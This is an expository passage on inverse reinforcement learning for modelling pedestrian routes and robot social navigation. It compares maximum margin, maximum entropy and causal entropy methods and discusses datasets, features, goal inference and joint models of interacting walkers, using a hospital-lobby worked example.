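The procedure subtracts the loss from the costs, which makes bad paths less costly, and runs an ordinary planner. It then raises the cost of the features along the path the planner finds, lowers the cost of those along the demonstrated path, and repeats. It never requires the partition function Z, so an infinite Z is not a problem. The planner followed roads in another part of the map after training on a single path drawn along a road in a satellite image, and kept to the trees after training on a path through trees. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell extended the method to non-linear costs and used it to steer an off-road vehicle over hundreds of kilometres.

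In those applications a teacher shows the robot what to do, but the people in the lobby disagree with one another, and the method handles that badly. If any route other than the one a walker took counts as a loss of 1, lowering B's cost below that of A and C by up to 1 reduces the slack of the 50 people who took B and increases the slack of the other 50 equally, so the total stays the same. Other changes to the costs are worse. The penalty on the size of the weights then sets both to zero, which implies that nobody minds distance or robots.

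If 60 people had taken B, 25 A and 15 C, a light penalty would make the fitted cost of B exactly 1 lower than that of either alternative. The result would be the same if 90 had taken B, so the fitted costs show which route was most popular but not by how much.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that maximum margin planning struggles when no single cost function makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens when people are imperfect, and also when the model lacks something they respond to. Ratliff and colleagues intended the method only to mimic behaviour and took no position on whether the demonstrator had a real cost function.

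In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) compared maximum margin planning with their own entropy method on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect hovering flights by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. They then learned costs from the flights with each method, computed the best controller for the learned costs and scored it on the true ones. The controller from maximum margin planning did poorly, while the one from the entropy method did at least as well as the demonstrations. But the imperfections in this test were random noise around an optimum, which is what a probabilistic model assumes, and people's mistakes may not fit that assumption.

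### Randomness over paths or over actions

Among probabilistic models, the main alternative places the randomness in each action. At every fork, the walker compares the cheapest way to finish after each option:

P(action) ∝ exp(−cost of the best path that begins with that action).

The maximum entropy model also yields step probabilities, but it computes them from Z, which counts all the continuations and not just the best.

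Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes of equal cost, two of which share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives 50% to the route that splits off at once and 25% to each of the other two, which divide the remaining 50% at a later fork. This effect is called *label bias*, a term from work on sequence labelling. It occurs because the action model divides probability separately at each fork, so paths through heavily branching areas lose probability.

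The lobby has the same layout, with routes A and B sharing their first 6 metres. The table shows the results of applying both models to the fitted weights, assuming that all three routes separate at the pharmacy door on the way back.

| Route | Cost | Path model, both directions | Action model, to the pharmacy | Action model, back to the lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.00 | 30% | 27% | 30% |
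| B | 20.49 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 21.41 | 20% | 29% | 20% |

On the way out, the action model predicts that people will choose C more often than A, although C costs more. On the way back, it predicts that they will choose A more often. It is hard to see why a fork's position should have this effect on people who know the building.

The path model may not be right either. Someone might first decide whether to go near the robots, and only then choose between A and B, in which case her choices would look more like those the action model predicts. Finding out which model predicts better requires data.

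### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who had logged over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours in twelve weeks. The researchers matched the GPS points to a network of more than 300,000 road segments and split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, noisy or circular. They then gave each model the start and destination of each of the 7,403 test trips.

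| Model | Average distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability of the driver's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

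The maximum entropy model performed best on every measure, and its advantages were statistically significant at the 1% level but small. It matched about one percentage point more distance than the better version of the action model, 3.5 points more than maximum margin planning, and 6.4 points more than the fastest route, which involves no learning. The better action model achieved five sixths of that improvement over the fastest route.

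The 1.06 difference in log-probability is more impressive. It means that the maximum entropy model assigned the drivers' routes nearly three times as much probability, on a geometric average. This matters to a robot that plans around several possible paths, not just the most likely one. Part of the advantage may come from considering only a restricted class of reasonably good paths, so that absurd ones get no probability.

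*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, suggests that better features can matter more than the choice between these models. It used the same drivers but trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, and added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment. The share of distance matched rose by 3.8 points over the first study to 82.6%, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route and about 62% for models that counted which way drivers had turned before. That rise is more than three times the gap between the path and action models, but more data and better features both contributed to it, in unknown proportions. A separate test of 55,725 decisions at junctions isolates the effect of time and traffic information, which raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%.

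The same paper also gives a reason to think that some of the remaining variation isn't error. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who regularly drove in the city to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snowfall. No route was the favourite of more than eight students in any situation, and 15 of the 21 changed their route with the circumstances. A model with one set of weights for everyone and no feature for snow can only represent these differences as randomness. The lobby shares of 30%, 50% and 20% could likewise come from 100 people who each always take their own favourite route. The fitted weights would still predict how the crowd divides among the routes, but they would describe each person's choices poorly.

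### Uncertain outcomes and causal entropy

In the taxi model, every turn leads to a known road, but a pedestrian at the kerb has to decide whether to cross before she knows if an approaching driver will let her.

Suppose a pedestrian can take a footbridge, whose cost we set to 0, or try to cross the road at the kerb. Half the time a driver stops, and crossing at the kerb costs 2 less than the bridge. Half the time she has to wait, and it costs 2 more. The two options have the same average cost.

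For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation in 2008 that multiplies the exponential weight of each path by the probability of the outcomes along it. The bridge has a weight of exp(0) = 1. The kerb has

0.5 × exp(2) + 0.5 × exp(−2) = 3.69 + 0.07 = 3.76,

so its probability is 3.76/4.76, or 79%. The lucky outcome contributes nearly all of the weight. Gleave and Toyer explain the error as a belief that the agent can pay a "log cost" to get the outcome she prefers. Here the price is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, a bargain for a saving of 2. No real pedestrian can make that purchase, because the choice belongs to the driver.

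When the model is fitted to data, the error ends up in the weights. If half of the observed pedestrians use the kerb, the approximation can reproduce this only by adding ln 3.76 = 1.32 to the kerb's cost. People would then appear to dislike crossing there when they are indifferent.

The remedy is to change which entropy the method maximises. The entropy of a whole path has two parts, the randomness of the walker's actions and the randomness of what happens to her. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results, simply because they are unpredictable. *Causal entropy* keeps only the first part. It adds up the uncertainty about each action, given what the walker knows when she takes it:

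causal entropy = Σ H(action at time t | states up to t and earlier actions).

Maximising this subject to feature matching leads to a small change in the backward pass. With V(s) again standing for the softened cost-to-go,

V(s) = −ln Σ exp(−c(s, a) − average of V(s′)), summed over the actions a.

The average is over the states s′ that action a might lead to. At the kerb, the average of −2 and +2 is 0, the same as for the bridge, so the model gives each option a probability of 50%. The 2008 approximation averages exp(−V) instead, which gives the most weight to lucky, low-cost outcomes.

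Ziebart and colleagues (2010) prove that this model has the lowest worst-case average log-loss among models that predict each action from what has happened so far. The setting is the earlier game against an opponent, played one step at a time. They note that the guarantee does not hold for methods that maximise another kind of entropy and then average over the future.

The correction matters more when the stakes are higher. If the kerb could save or lose only 0.5, the approximation would give it a probability of 53%, which is hardly worth correcting. If it could save or lose 5, the probability would be 99%. When someone walks past parked robots, each step has a known result, so the two methods agree exactly. The correction is worth making at road crossings, or wherever people commit to a move before they know how a vehicle or another walker will respond.

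The causal entropy model uses only the average cost of an uncertain outcome, so it cannot represent a dislike of risk separately. If a pedestrian takes the bridge to avoid uncertainty, the fitted model will represent this as an extra cost of using the kerb.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) describes another limit of the usual algorithm, which uses only the current state even though the theory allows an action to depend on everything that came before. In Heim's example, ships from the east and the west pass through the same channel, after which those from the east always turn northeast and those from the west northwest. A model based only on a ship's current position gives each turn a probability of one half. The same problem would arise if people from two different lifts passed through one doorway and then turned according to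 which lift they had used. The modeller can add the starting point to the state, but this makes the state space larger.

### When similar routes count separately

When outcomes are deterministic, both versions of the method keep the exponential rule, which rests on two strong assumptions about people. One is that only differences in cost matter. At the lobby's cost of 1.43 per metre, the rule gives odds of about 17 to 1 that a walker chooses a 10-metre path over an otherwise identical 12-metre path. It gives the same odds for paths of 200 and 202 metres, where most people would probably not notice the difference.

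The other claim is that the relative popularity of two paths doesn't depend on which other paths are available. This is a version of an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Gérard Debreu published a counterexample the following year, and Amos Tversky later attributed the axiom's failures to similarity between options, according to the history in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019).

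The exponential formula can go wrong in the lobby if the hospital places a row of plants along route C, dividing it into two lanes of the same length, both well away from the robots. The formula then divides the probability among four paths. Each lane has a weight of 0.2, the same as C had before, while A has 0.3 and B has 0.5.

These weights add up to 1.2, so the two lanes together get 0.4/1.2, or 33%, compared with 20% for C before the plants arrived. The predicted share of people who avoid the robots has risen by two thirds, even though nobody has a new reason to avoid them.

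Refitting the weights does not remove the problem. If 20% of people still go that way, 10% in each lane, the new weights must make each lane less attractive than C was. The cost of a metre rises from 1.43 to 2.12, and the cost of a close pass rises from 3.37 to 4.75. People now appear about 50% more averse to walking, only because of a row of plants. Near-duplicates are everywhere on an open floor, because a wide space allows many slightly different paths, while a narrow gap allows only a few.

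Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) ∝ exp(−θ·f(path)) / Σ similarity(path, other path).

The sum runs over all paths, including the path itself. Similarity is greatest when two paths have identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. A procedure fits the curve's width to a sample of paths. In the lobby, each lane has one exact duplicate, so each lane's weight is halved. If A, B and C are otherwise dissimilar, the lanes get 10% each and A and B return to 30% and 50%.

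The similarity sum does not involve θ, so the gradient is still the model's average features minus the demonstrated ones. It is harder to compute, though, because similarity depends on whole paths and does not split into costs per step, so the backward pass no longer applies directly. Bobu and colleagues use finite samples of paths instead.

Their main evidence about people is an online study in which participants chose among paths drawn around an obstacle on a grid. Data from 77 participants were usable. With one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw two extra paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential model predicted that the share choosing the left path would fall to 23%, and the similarity model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. In this group, 41% chose the left, which differed significantly from the exponential model's prediction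 but not from the similarity model's.

This is good evidence against treating near-duplicates as independent options, but weaker evidence for this remedy. Only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the true share could plausibly be from about 25% to 56%. The researchers also set the similarities by hand for this test, counting the left path as unique and the three right-hand paths as one group. If they had computed similarity from length and number of turns alone, all four paths would have counted as identical, and the remedy would have changed nothing. For pedestrians, too, the result depends on whether the features include what makes two routes feel alike.

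In simulations, each model inferred preferences better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so which one works better depends on how people really choose. The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and checked whether the inferred preferences stayed the same when they changed the sample of alternative paths. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, with one demonstration at a time, the similarity model was more consistent for small samples, but the difference disappeared with samples of 300 or more.

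When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the ordinary exponential model was the more consistent of the two. Their explanation is that a demonstration with few similar alternatives strongly influences the exponential model, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. The pooled result is the closer comparison for pedestrian recordings, which usually combine data from many people. But a consistent model can still be inaccurate, and they leave open which model comes nearer to people's real preferences when there are many varied demonstrations.

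## Choosing the map, the goals and the features for pedestrian data

The lobby example started from a finished table of routes, lengths and close passes. A camera supplies only positions, many times a second. To build such a table from them, the modeller tracks each person, lays a grid or a graph over the floor, gives everyone a goal, computes the features and sets some recordings aside for testing. Each step assumes something about the walkers. If an assumption is wrong, fitting usually still returns cost weights, but the mistake distorts them.

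### Recordings and tracks

Many studies take their tracks from two public collections, ETH and UCY, named after ETH Zurich and the University of Cyprus. ETH shows two outdoor places in Zurich from above. *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner* (Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2014) describes the first as a busy pavement beside a hotel entrance, where two streams of people pass in opposite directions. At the second, the university's main building, people arrive from several sides and merge into a narrower passage. Annotators marked everyone's position and velocity by hand.

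UCY has five recordings, two from a moderately busy university campus and three from a quieter pavement. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used them to train a simulated robot. They first had to convert the camera's view into a floor plan, which also gave a rough pixel-to-metre conversion. They then removed inaccessible areas, paths with collisions and other anomalies. That left 365 and 341 people in the two campus recordings and 443 on the pavement.

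Neither collection includes a robot, so neither can be used to learn how much people mind a robot coming close. Both record where people left the camera's view, but not where they meant to go. In the ETH data, Ramón-Vigo and colleagues found that a walker's nearest neighbour usually moves in the same direction, sometimes comes the opposite way, and hardly ever crosses at another angle. There is therefore almost no data for estimating a weight on cutting across someone's path. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) classes both collections as sparse crowds, and questions whether prediction methods that do well on them would work in crowds where people pass, weave and yield.

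Cleaning the data can remove real behaviour along with errors. People occasionally bump into each other, so deleting every path with a collision makes contact look more costly than it is. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues wanted examples of people avoiding one another, so they kept only walkers who had moved at least 2 metres and who had someone in the 4-metre square ahead of them for at least six time steps. They also kept only speeds between 0.7 and 2.1 metres per second. These filters sensibly exclude people waiting for a bus, but also anyone who nearly stops to let another person through, so a cost function fitted to the remaining walks cannot represent that courtesy.

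Small measurement errors can greatly distort the fitted weights. Suppose tracker noise raises the average length of the recorded walks in the lobby from 12 metres to 12.1, while the model still uses the true lengths of 10, 12 and 15 metres. The only probabilities that match averages of 12.1 metres and 1.1 close passes are 40%, 30% and 30%. The fitted weights are then −0.29 per metre and −0.86 per close pass, as if people liked both walking farther and passing close to robots. If the recorded average length exceeds 12.25 metres, no probabilities can match both averages.

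An error of that size is easy to make. If positions are recorded 25 times a second, each with a random sideways error of about 1 centimetre, the recorded path of someone walking at 1.34 metres per second will be about 3% too long, or 0.4 metres on a 12-metre walk. The weights are so sensitive because length and close passes are almost perfectly correlated in the lobby. The remedy is to assign each track to the route or cells it follows, and to measure the demonstrations and the model's paths in the same way.

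Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, deal with tracking errors inside the model. They treat the walker's true positions as hidden and add a term to the cost of each possible path:

cost(path) = θ·f(path) − θ_tracker × Σ ln P(tracker reading | true position)

A path's cost rises with its distance from the tracker's readings, and training sets the weight of this distance, θ_tracker. If the tracker is unreliable, θ_tracker falls and the features of the scene count for more. With the start and goal known, this method reduced one tracker's average error from 52.1 to 1.4 pixels on the floor plan, and another's from 19.9 to 5.3. The first tracker reported only high-confidence detections and left long gaps, whereas the second never lost anyone but tended to drift away from the person, so gaps seem easier to repair than drift.

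### A grid, a graph or neither

Most of these models use a grid, and the steps it permits affect the weights. With four directions, all paths between opposite corners that never turn back have the same length, whether they cut diagonally across the floor or follow two walls. If people prefer the diagonal, the model cannot attribute this to length, so it attributes it to another feature, such as distance from the walls. Allowing diagonal steps reduces the grid's largest overestimate of straight-line distance from 41% to 8%.

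Cell size also affects the weight of the close-pass feature. On half-metre cells, gaps of 40 and 60 centimetres between two people may look the same. The feature then mixes uncomfortable encounters with acceptable ones, and its weight shrinks. Smaller cells avoid this, but they slow the fitting and make an infinite Z more likely.

A graph of a few junctions and connecting paths is much smaller than a grid, but it assumes that nobody walks anywhere else. If the modeller's graph of the lobby leaves out route C, the 20 people who took it have to be dropped. Comparing A with B then leaves only one of the lobby's two equations:

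θ_close − 2θ_length = 0.51

Weights of 0 per metre and 0.51 per close pass fit perfectly, and so do weights of 1.43 and 3.37, or 10 and 20.51. The pair the optimiser returns depends on its starting point.

Ramón-Vigo and colleagues use no map. Their state is the nearest person's distance, bearing and direction of movement relative to the walker, in coarse bins. Because the state doesn't include the walker's location, the same costs can apply anywhere. But it also leaves out the walker's destination. If someone turns left because her office is on the left, the model can only attribute the turn to the person nearest to her.

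### Where each person was going

In training, modellers usually take the last observed position as the goal. Baghi and Dudek's simulator, for example, replaces one recorded pedestrian with the robot, which has to get within 10 centimetres of that pedestrian's final position. This rule ensures that every demonstration reaches its goal, but it assumes that people wanted to be where the recording ended. It puts the goal at the edge of the frame when someone walks out of the camera's view, and at a pillar when the tracker loses someone behind it.

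The rule also doesn't account for errands along the way. Suppose 10 of the 20 people on route C went that way to read a noticeboard. Without them, the shares of A, B and C are 33%, 56% and 11%, and the fitted weights are 2.12 per metre and 4.75 per close pass. Including them lowers the weights to the earlier values of 1.43 and 3.37. Since the model has no noticeboard, their detour makes everyone appear to mind distance a third less. The fit still matches the averages exactly, so the output doesn't show the error.

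A known goal can also make a test too easy to show whether the features matter. In *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, Rehder and Kloeden predicted the movement of pedestrians in four-second clips filmed from a car. Their method spreads probability forwards from the current position and backwards from the destination, and multiplies the two. When they supplied the true end point, including kerbs, obstacles or pavements in the model made little difference, and only the road had a noticeable effect. They attribute this to the known goal, which influences the prediction much more than these features do. People walk only about 5 metres in four seconds, so fixing both ends of the path leaves little room for any feature to change the prediction.

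A robot in use has to infer the goal. Suppose it has watched someone walk from the lifts, A, to a point B in the middle of the lobby, and C is a place she might be going. Kitani and colleagues, following Ziebart and colleagues, obtain the probability of each goal from Bayes' rule, which multiplies its prior probability by the chance of seeing this walk if that were the goal. A walker heading for C takes a complete path with probability exp(−cost)/Z(A to C). Adding up all complete paths that begin with the observed stretch leaves the cost of that stretch as a common factor, and the continuations add up to Z(B to C). Therefore

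P(goal C | path A to B) ∝ exp(−cost of the path) × Z(B to C)/Z(A to C) × P(C).

P(C) is the prior, for instance the share of earlier visitors who went to C.

Suppose the two possible goals are the pharmacy and the café, with equal priors. The observed path has cost 3. From A, Z is exp(−5) to either goal. From B, Z is exp(−2.2) to the pharmacy and exp(−4) to the café.

| Goal | Chance of this path if that is the goal | Posterior |
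|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | exp(−3 − 2.2 + 5) = exp(−0.2) = 0.82 | 86% |
| Café | exp(−3 − 4 + 5) = exp(−2) = 0.14 | 14% |

Each exponent measures the walker's detour on the way to one goal, as extra cost. The softened cost from the lifts to either goal was 5. Her path since then has a cost of 3, and the remaining cost is 2.2 to the pharmacy or 4 to the café. The total is therefore 5.2 for the pharmacy, which is 0.2 more than at the lifts, and 7 for the café, which is 2 more.

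The priors can reverse the result. If only one visitor in ten goes to the pharmacy, its posterior probability is 40%. The size of the weights also matters, because doubling all the exponents in the example would raise the 86% to 97%. A robot whose fitted weights are too large will assign high probabilities to people's goals too early.

When each step has a definite result, Kitani and colleagues avoid a separate backward pass for every possible goal in the formula by exchanging the roles of start and goal. One pass outwards from A and another from B then give Z for every C. These passes also count paths that cross C and return to it, but this multiplies both values of Z by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

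Someone still has to list the candidate goals. Kitani and colleagues used points on the outlines of visible cars for people walking to a car, and points along the edge of the scene for people leaving it. If the real goal is missing, the posterior over the listed goals still adds up to one, so the robot may become confident about a wrong goal. In their test, the error of the predicted paths was close to its minimum for most activities once the model was given about 30% of the walk.

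Inferring goals helps mainly when predicting further ahead. Rehder and Kloeden compared their model, which had to infer the goals, with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that here assumed constant velocity. The filter was slightly better for the first second, but the model was clearly better beyond 1.5 seconds.

### Features of the scene

Apart from the goal, only the features can explain why someone took one path rather than another. Kitani and colleagues used 92 surveillance videos from two outdoor scenes, in which people walked to a car, left a car or crossed the scene. An image-labelling program estimated where each of nine labels applied, including grass, pavement, kerb, building and car. Each label's probability at a given spot, together with three measures of distance to it that fade at different rates, gave 36 features. Three blurred versions of the tracker's output and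 a constant for travel time brought the total to 40.

They scored each model by its average log-loss per step, where lower is better.

| Model | Log-loss | Equivalent probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, scene features | 1.594 | 20% |
| Scene features, one step ahead | 1.935 | 14% |
| Counts of past movements at each spot | 2.152 | 12% |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 11% |

The maximum entropy model learned that people would take the pavement even though cutting across the car park was shorter. Predictions based on counts of past movements were hardly better than a random walk, because most spots had too few recorded visits. Features help by pooling the evidence, so a step on one stretch of pavement provides information about all the others.

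The gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret. Both models had scene features, but the maximum entropy model also received the true destination, which a model that looks one step ahead cannot use. Some of the maximum entropy model's advantage must come from having the destination. The features describe only the static surroundings, so they cannot explain why someone steps aside for another person.

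### Features of the crowd

Other people are harder to turn into features, because they move and because a walker sees only some of them. If the modeller computes crowd density from the complete recording, it includes crowds the walker couldn't see, such as one around a corner. When the walker then runs into that crowd, the fitted cost of crowding comes out too low, because the model treats the route as if the walker had known the crowd was there.

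In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (2010), Henry, Vollmer and colleagues used a crowd simulator and described each step by its length, the density of people at its end, and how those people were moving relative to the walker. They divided density into four bins and movement into twelve, combining four ranges of direction with three of speed. Each bin has its own weight, so the cost doesn't have to be proportional to density and can rise steeply between moderate and heavy crowding.

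Three *Gaussian processes* estimated the features where the walker could not see, one for density and one for each of the two components of flow. A Gaussian process infers the value of a quantity at one place from measurements nearby, and falls back on a prior estimate where there are none. The method subtracts the average map of the building from what the walker sees, smooths the differences across the floor, and adds them back to the map. If a corridor is usually half full and the visible end is packed, the estimate is above half full for the next few metres and returns to half full further on.

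During training, the algorithm likewise updates the features within a small window around the walker at every time step. It then computes the model's paths to the goal and compares them with the walker's actual path over the next few steps only, so the weights reflect what she could have known at the time. Both Henry and Kitani update the weights by multiplying them by a positive factor, so a weight can never change sign. If all weights start positive, the cost of walking with the flow can become low but can never turn into a reward.

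The learned costs were low for moving with the flow and much higher for other directions. Over six runs, Henry and colleagues measured the distance between the planner's path and the one the simulator chose for a person. The average distance was 0.9 for the learned costs and 1.4 for the shortest path, and the largest distances were 2.3 and 3.3. This evidence is encouraging but weak. The shortest path ignores people, so almost any sensible rule about crowds might beat it. The simulated people also choose their paths by minimising a cost function, as the method assumes, but real people may not.

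### Features from the robot's own sensor

In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Pineau recorded their demonstrations on the robot itself, a powered wheelchair with a depth camera. An expert drove it among people, mostly in an open laboratory, for 17 recordings of one to three minutes each. This has two advantages over filming pedestrians from above: the features come from the same sensor that the robot will use later, and the people are reacting to a wheelchair.

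The program divides the floor in front of the wheelchair into cells, without trying to track individuals. It follows the movement of points in the camera image to estimate whether anyone is about to enter a cell. Each cell has 12 yes-or-no features, for high, medium and low values of four quantities. These are the fitted weights:

| Quantity | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of people | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
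| Speed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Risk that someone moves into the cell | 1.7 | 1.2 | −2.3 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

A crowded cell far from the goal costs 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0 if the people are leaving it. An empty cell that is also far from the goal costs −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8 if someone is about to step into it. The driver evidently steered by where people were going to be. If paths could loop, negative costs could let a path keep lowering its total cost forever, but this wheelchair can only move forwards.

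Kim and Pineau suggest that the weights for speed were zero because people in a crowd walk at similar speeds, so the feature explained little. They also used a penalty that removes features the data do not support. The zeros therefore do not show that the driver was indifferent to speed, but they do mean that the planner would treat someone running down the corridor like anyone else.

They compared the learned planner with a human driver and with the dynamic window approach, a standard method for avoiding obstacles. Each drove through every situation ten times. The table gives the average closest distance to a pedestrian.

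| Situation | Human driver | Learned costs | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, head-on | 1.64 m | 1.62 m | 1.16 m |
| One person, crossing | 1.49 m | 1.50 m | 0.75 m |
| Several people | 1.00 m | 1.13 m | 0.86 m |
| Busy university hallway | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 0.73 m |

When a person crossed from the right, the learned planner steered behind her, as the driver did. The dynamic window approach steered away from her current position, which put the wheelchair in her path and often forced it to stop. The first three rows are the better evidence. In the hallway, the person in the wheelchair could take over, and issued 18% of the commands with the learned costs and 68% with the dynamic window approach. Kim and Pineau attribute most of the interventions with the learned costs to the camera's narrow view. It missed people beside the wheelchair, and changing the weights can't correct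 for a feature that the sensor doesn't measure.

### Setting recordings aside

The test data should contain people, and preferably places, that the training data do not. If the modeller cuts each walk into short pieces and then divides the pieces at random, pieces of the same walk end up in both the training and test sets. Rehder and Kloeden let their four-second clips overlap by up to two seconds, but they separated the training and test sequences before cutting them into clips. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues cut 103 episodes from the walks of 51 people in one ETH scene and 47 from the walks of 28 people in the other, and tested on other people.

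Holding back a whole scene is a harder test. Kitani and colleagues found that a model trained on their second scene predicted paths in the first almost as well as one trained there, with average errors of 10.4 and 9.9 pixels. A model trained on the first scene predicted paths in the second better than one trained there, with average errors of 7.5 and 9.0 pixels. They think this is because the first scene supplied more training paths. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues also found that little accuracy was lost when a model trained on one of the two ETH scenes was tested on the other. The average error in predicted speed was 0.27 and 0.33 metres per second when the model was tested on the scene it was trained on, and 0.30 and 0.26 when it was tested on the other scene. In both studies, though, the two scenes were very similar.

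### Features or algorithm

Most of these comparisons change the features and the algorithm together. The shortest-path baseline in Henry's simulator used neither crowd features nor learned weights. The dynamic window approach differed from Kim and Pineau's planner in both features and algorithm, and it also used a laser instead of a camera.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds* (2014), Vasquez, Okal and Arras objected that researchers usually picked features ad hoc, without checking how much the choice affected the robot's task. They built a common software framework and compared two inverse reinforcement learning methods and several sets of features in large simulations, using both objective and subjective measures. According to Baghi and Dudek, the features in the 2014 study combined information about how nearby pedestrians move, and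 the learned weights were better than hand-tuned ones. This result supports learning the weights, but it does not establish whether the features or the algorithm mattered more.

Other evidence, like the Pittsburgh taxi studies, suggests that features matter more than the choice of model. Kim and Pineau used a Bayesian method built on the action model, yet their wheelchair kept nearly the same distances as a human driver.

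In *Analyzing the relevance of features for a social navigation task*, Ramon-Vigo, Perez-Higueras and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the features. Observers watched 48 runs in which a robot approached a person and returned, and pressed a key whenever the robot seemed to behave badly. The researchers then trained a classifier to reproduce these judgements. For the return trips, features of the nearest person's position and movement gave 67% agreement on bad behaviour and 87% on good. Adding the robot's own speed and rate of turning raised these figures to 94% and 93%. Even with the extra features, a single classifier for all situations did poorly, and much worse than separate ones for approaching and returning. Evidently the same distance from a person can be fine in one situation and rude in another. The percentages are probably too high, because the researchers divided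 the samples at random, so moments from one run could appear in both training and testing.

Adding features does not always improve predictions. In the 2014 study of the ETH scenes, summing the learned values for everyone nearby, instead of using only the nearest person, made predictions no better overall and sometimes worse. Pairwise preferences may not be additive, in which case the model needs features of the joint trajectory (everyone's paths taken together). A neural network could also learn features that researchers did not think to specify.

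A modeller can compare the choice of algorithm with the choice of features by fitting two algorithms with each of two feature sets and scoring all four models on the same unseen people. The models should infer the goals during the test, because supplying the true goals can hide differences between features, as it did for Rehder and Kloeden.

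## Fitting costs when people react to one another

In a grid model, crowd features let a walker respond to the people around her, but her movements don't affect their paths. When two people meet in a corridor, each adjusts to the other. Including both people in the state would capture this, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of people. The 20-by-30-metre floor has 2,400 half-metre cells, so two people can occupy it in 5.8 million ways and three people in 14 billion, even without including their speeds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* (Gonon and Billard, 2023) gives this growth as the reason grid methods usually treat other people as fixed inputs.

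Modelling each person separately and combining the predictions doesn't work either. Suppose two people in a corridor step aside at the same moment, each to their own right or left. They pass if both choose the same side and collide otherwise. Let the encounter cost 0 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 5 if they collide. The table compares the exponential formula for the pair with two separate models in which each person steps right as often as under that formula, 73% of the time.

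| Outcome | Cost | One model of the pair | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| Both left | 1 | 26.6% | 7.4% |
| Collision | 5 | 1.0% | 39.5% |

The separate models describe each person correctly, but they still predict a collision in two encounters out of five because they leave out how people's choices of side depend on each other.

### A probability for the whole encounter

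Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the maximum entropy formula to the joint trajectory of everyone in the encounter:

P(joint trajectory) ∝ exp(−θ·f(joint trajectory)).

Each person's path is represented as a cubic spline rather than on a grid. A cubic spline is a chain of smooth curves joined at control points, which fix the person's position and velocity at certain times. A few control points are enough to describe a continuous path as a short list of numbers, from which a program can calculate speed and acceleration at any moment.

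The cost has five physical features, each added up over time and over all the people:

| Feature | Contribution of each person |
|---|---|
| Time | ∫ 1 dt |
| Speed | ∫ speed² dt |
| Acceleration | ∫ acceleration² dt |
| Closeness to people | ∫ 1/distance² dt, for every other person |
| Closeness to obstacles | ∫ 1/distance² dt, for the nearest obstacle |

The time and speed features together produce a preferred walking speed. Someone who covers D metres at a steady speed v takes D/v seconds, and her speed feature is v² × D/v = Dv. The combined cost is D(θ_time/v + θ_speed × v), which is lowest at v = √(θ_time/θ_speed). If people prefer to walk at 1.34 metres per second, the fitted θ_time should be about 1.8 times θ_speed.

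Under the feature for closeness to people, strolling with a friend can count as more uncomfortable than brushing past a stranger. The feature integrates 1/distance² over time. For two people who pass each other in straight lines, the integral is π/(gap × relative speed), which is 2.3 if each walks at 1.34 metres per second and the gap is half a metre. For two friends who stroll side by side for ten seconds, 0.7 metres apart, it is 20, nearly nine times as much.

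### Passing classes

Two people can pass each other on the right or on the left, and gradually changing one kind of pass into the other would make them collide. A *passing class*, or homotopy class, is a set of joint trajectories that can be deformed into one another without a collision. Trajectories in which someone walks around a pillar on different sides also belong to different classes.

Kretzschmar and colleagues model the choice of class separately from the details of the movement:

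P(joint trajectory) = P(class) × P(joint trajectory, given the class).

The five physical features, with the same weights in every class, determine the second factor. P(class) follows its own exponential formula, with its own weights and three more features. The first feature measures the sides on which people pass, so that the model can learn a local habit of keeping right. It adds up, over all pairs, the angle through which the line from one person to the other turns during the encounter, which is positive if they pass on the right and negative if they pass on the left. The second feature counts how often someone walks between members of a group, if the program can identify the groups. The third is the lowest cost of any joint trajectory in the class.

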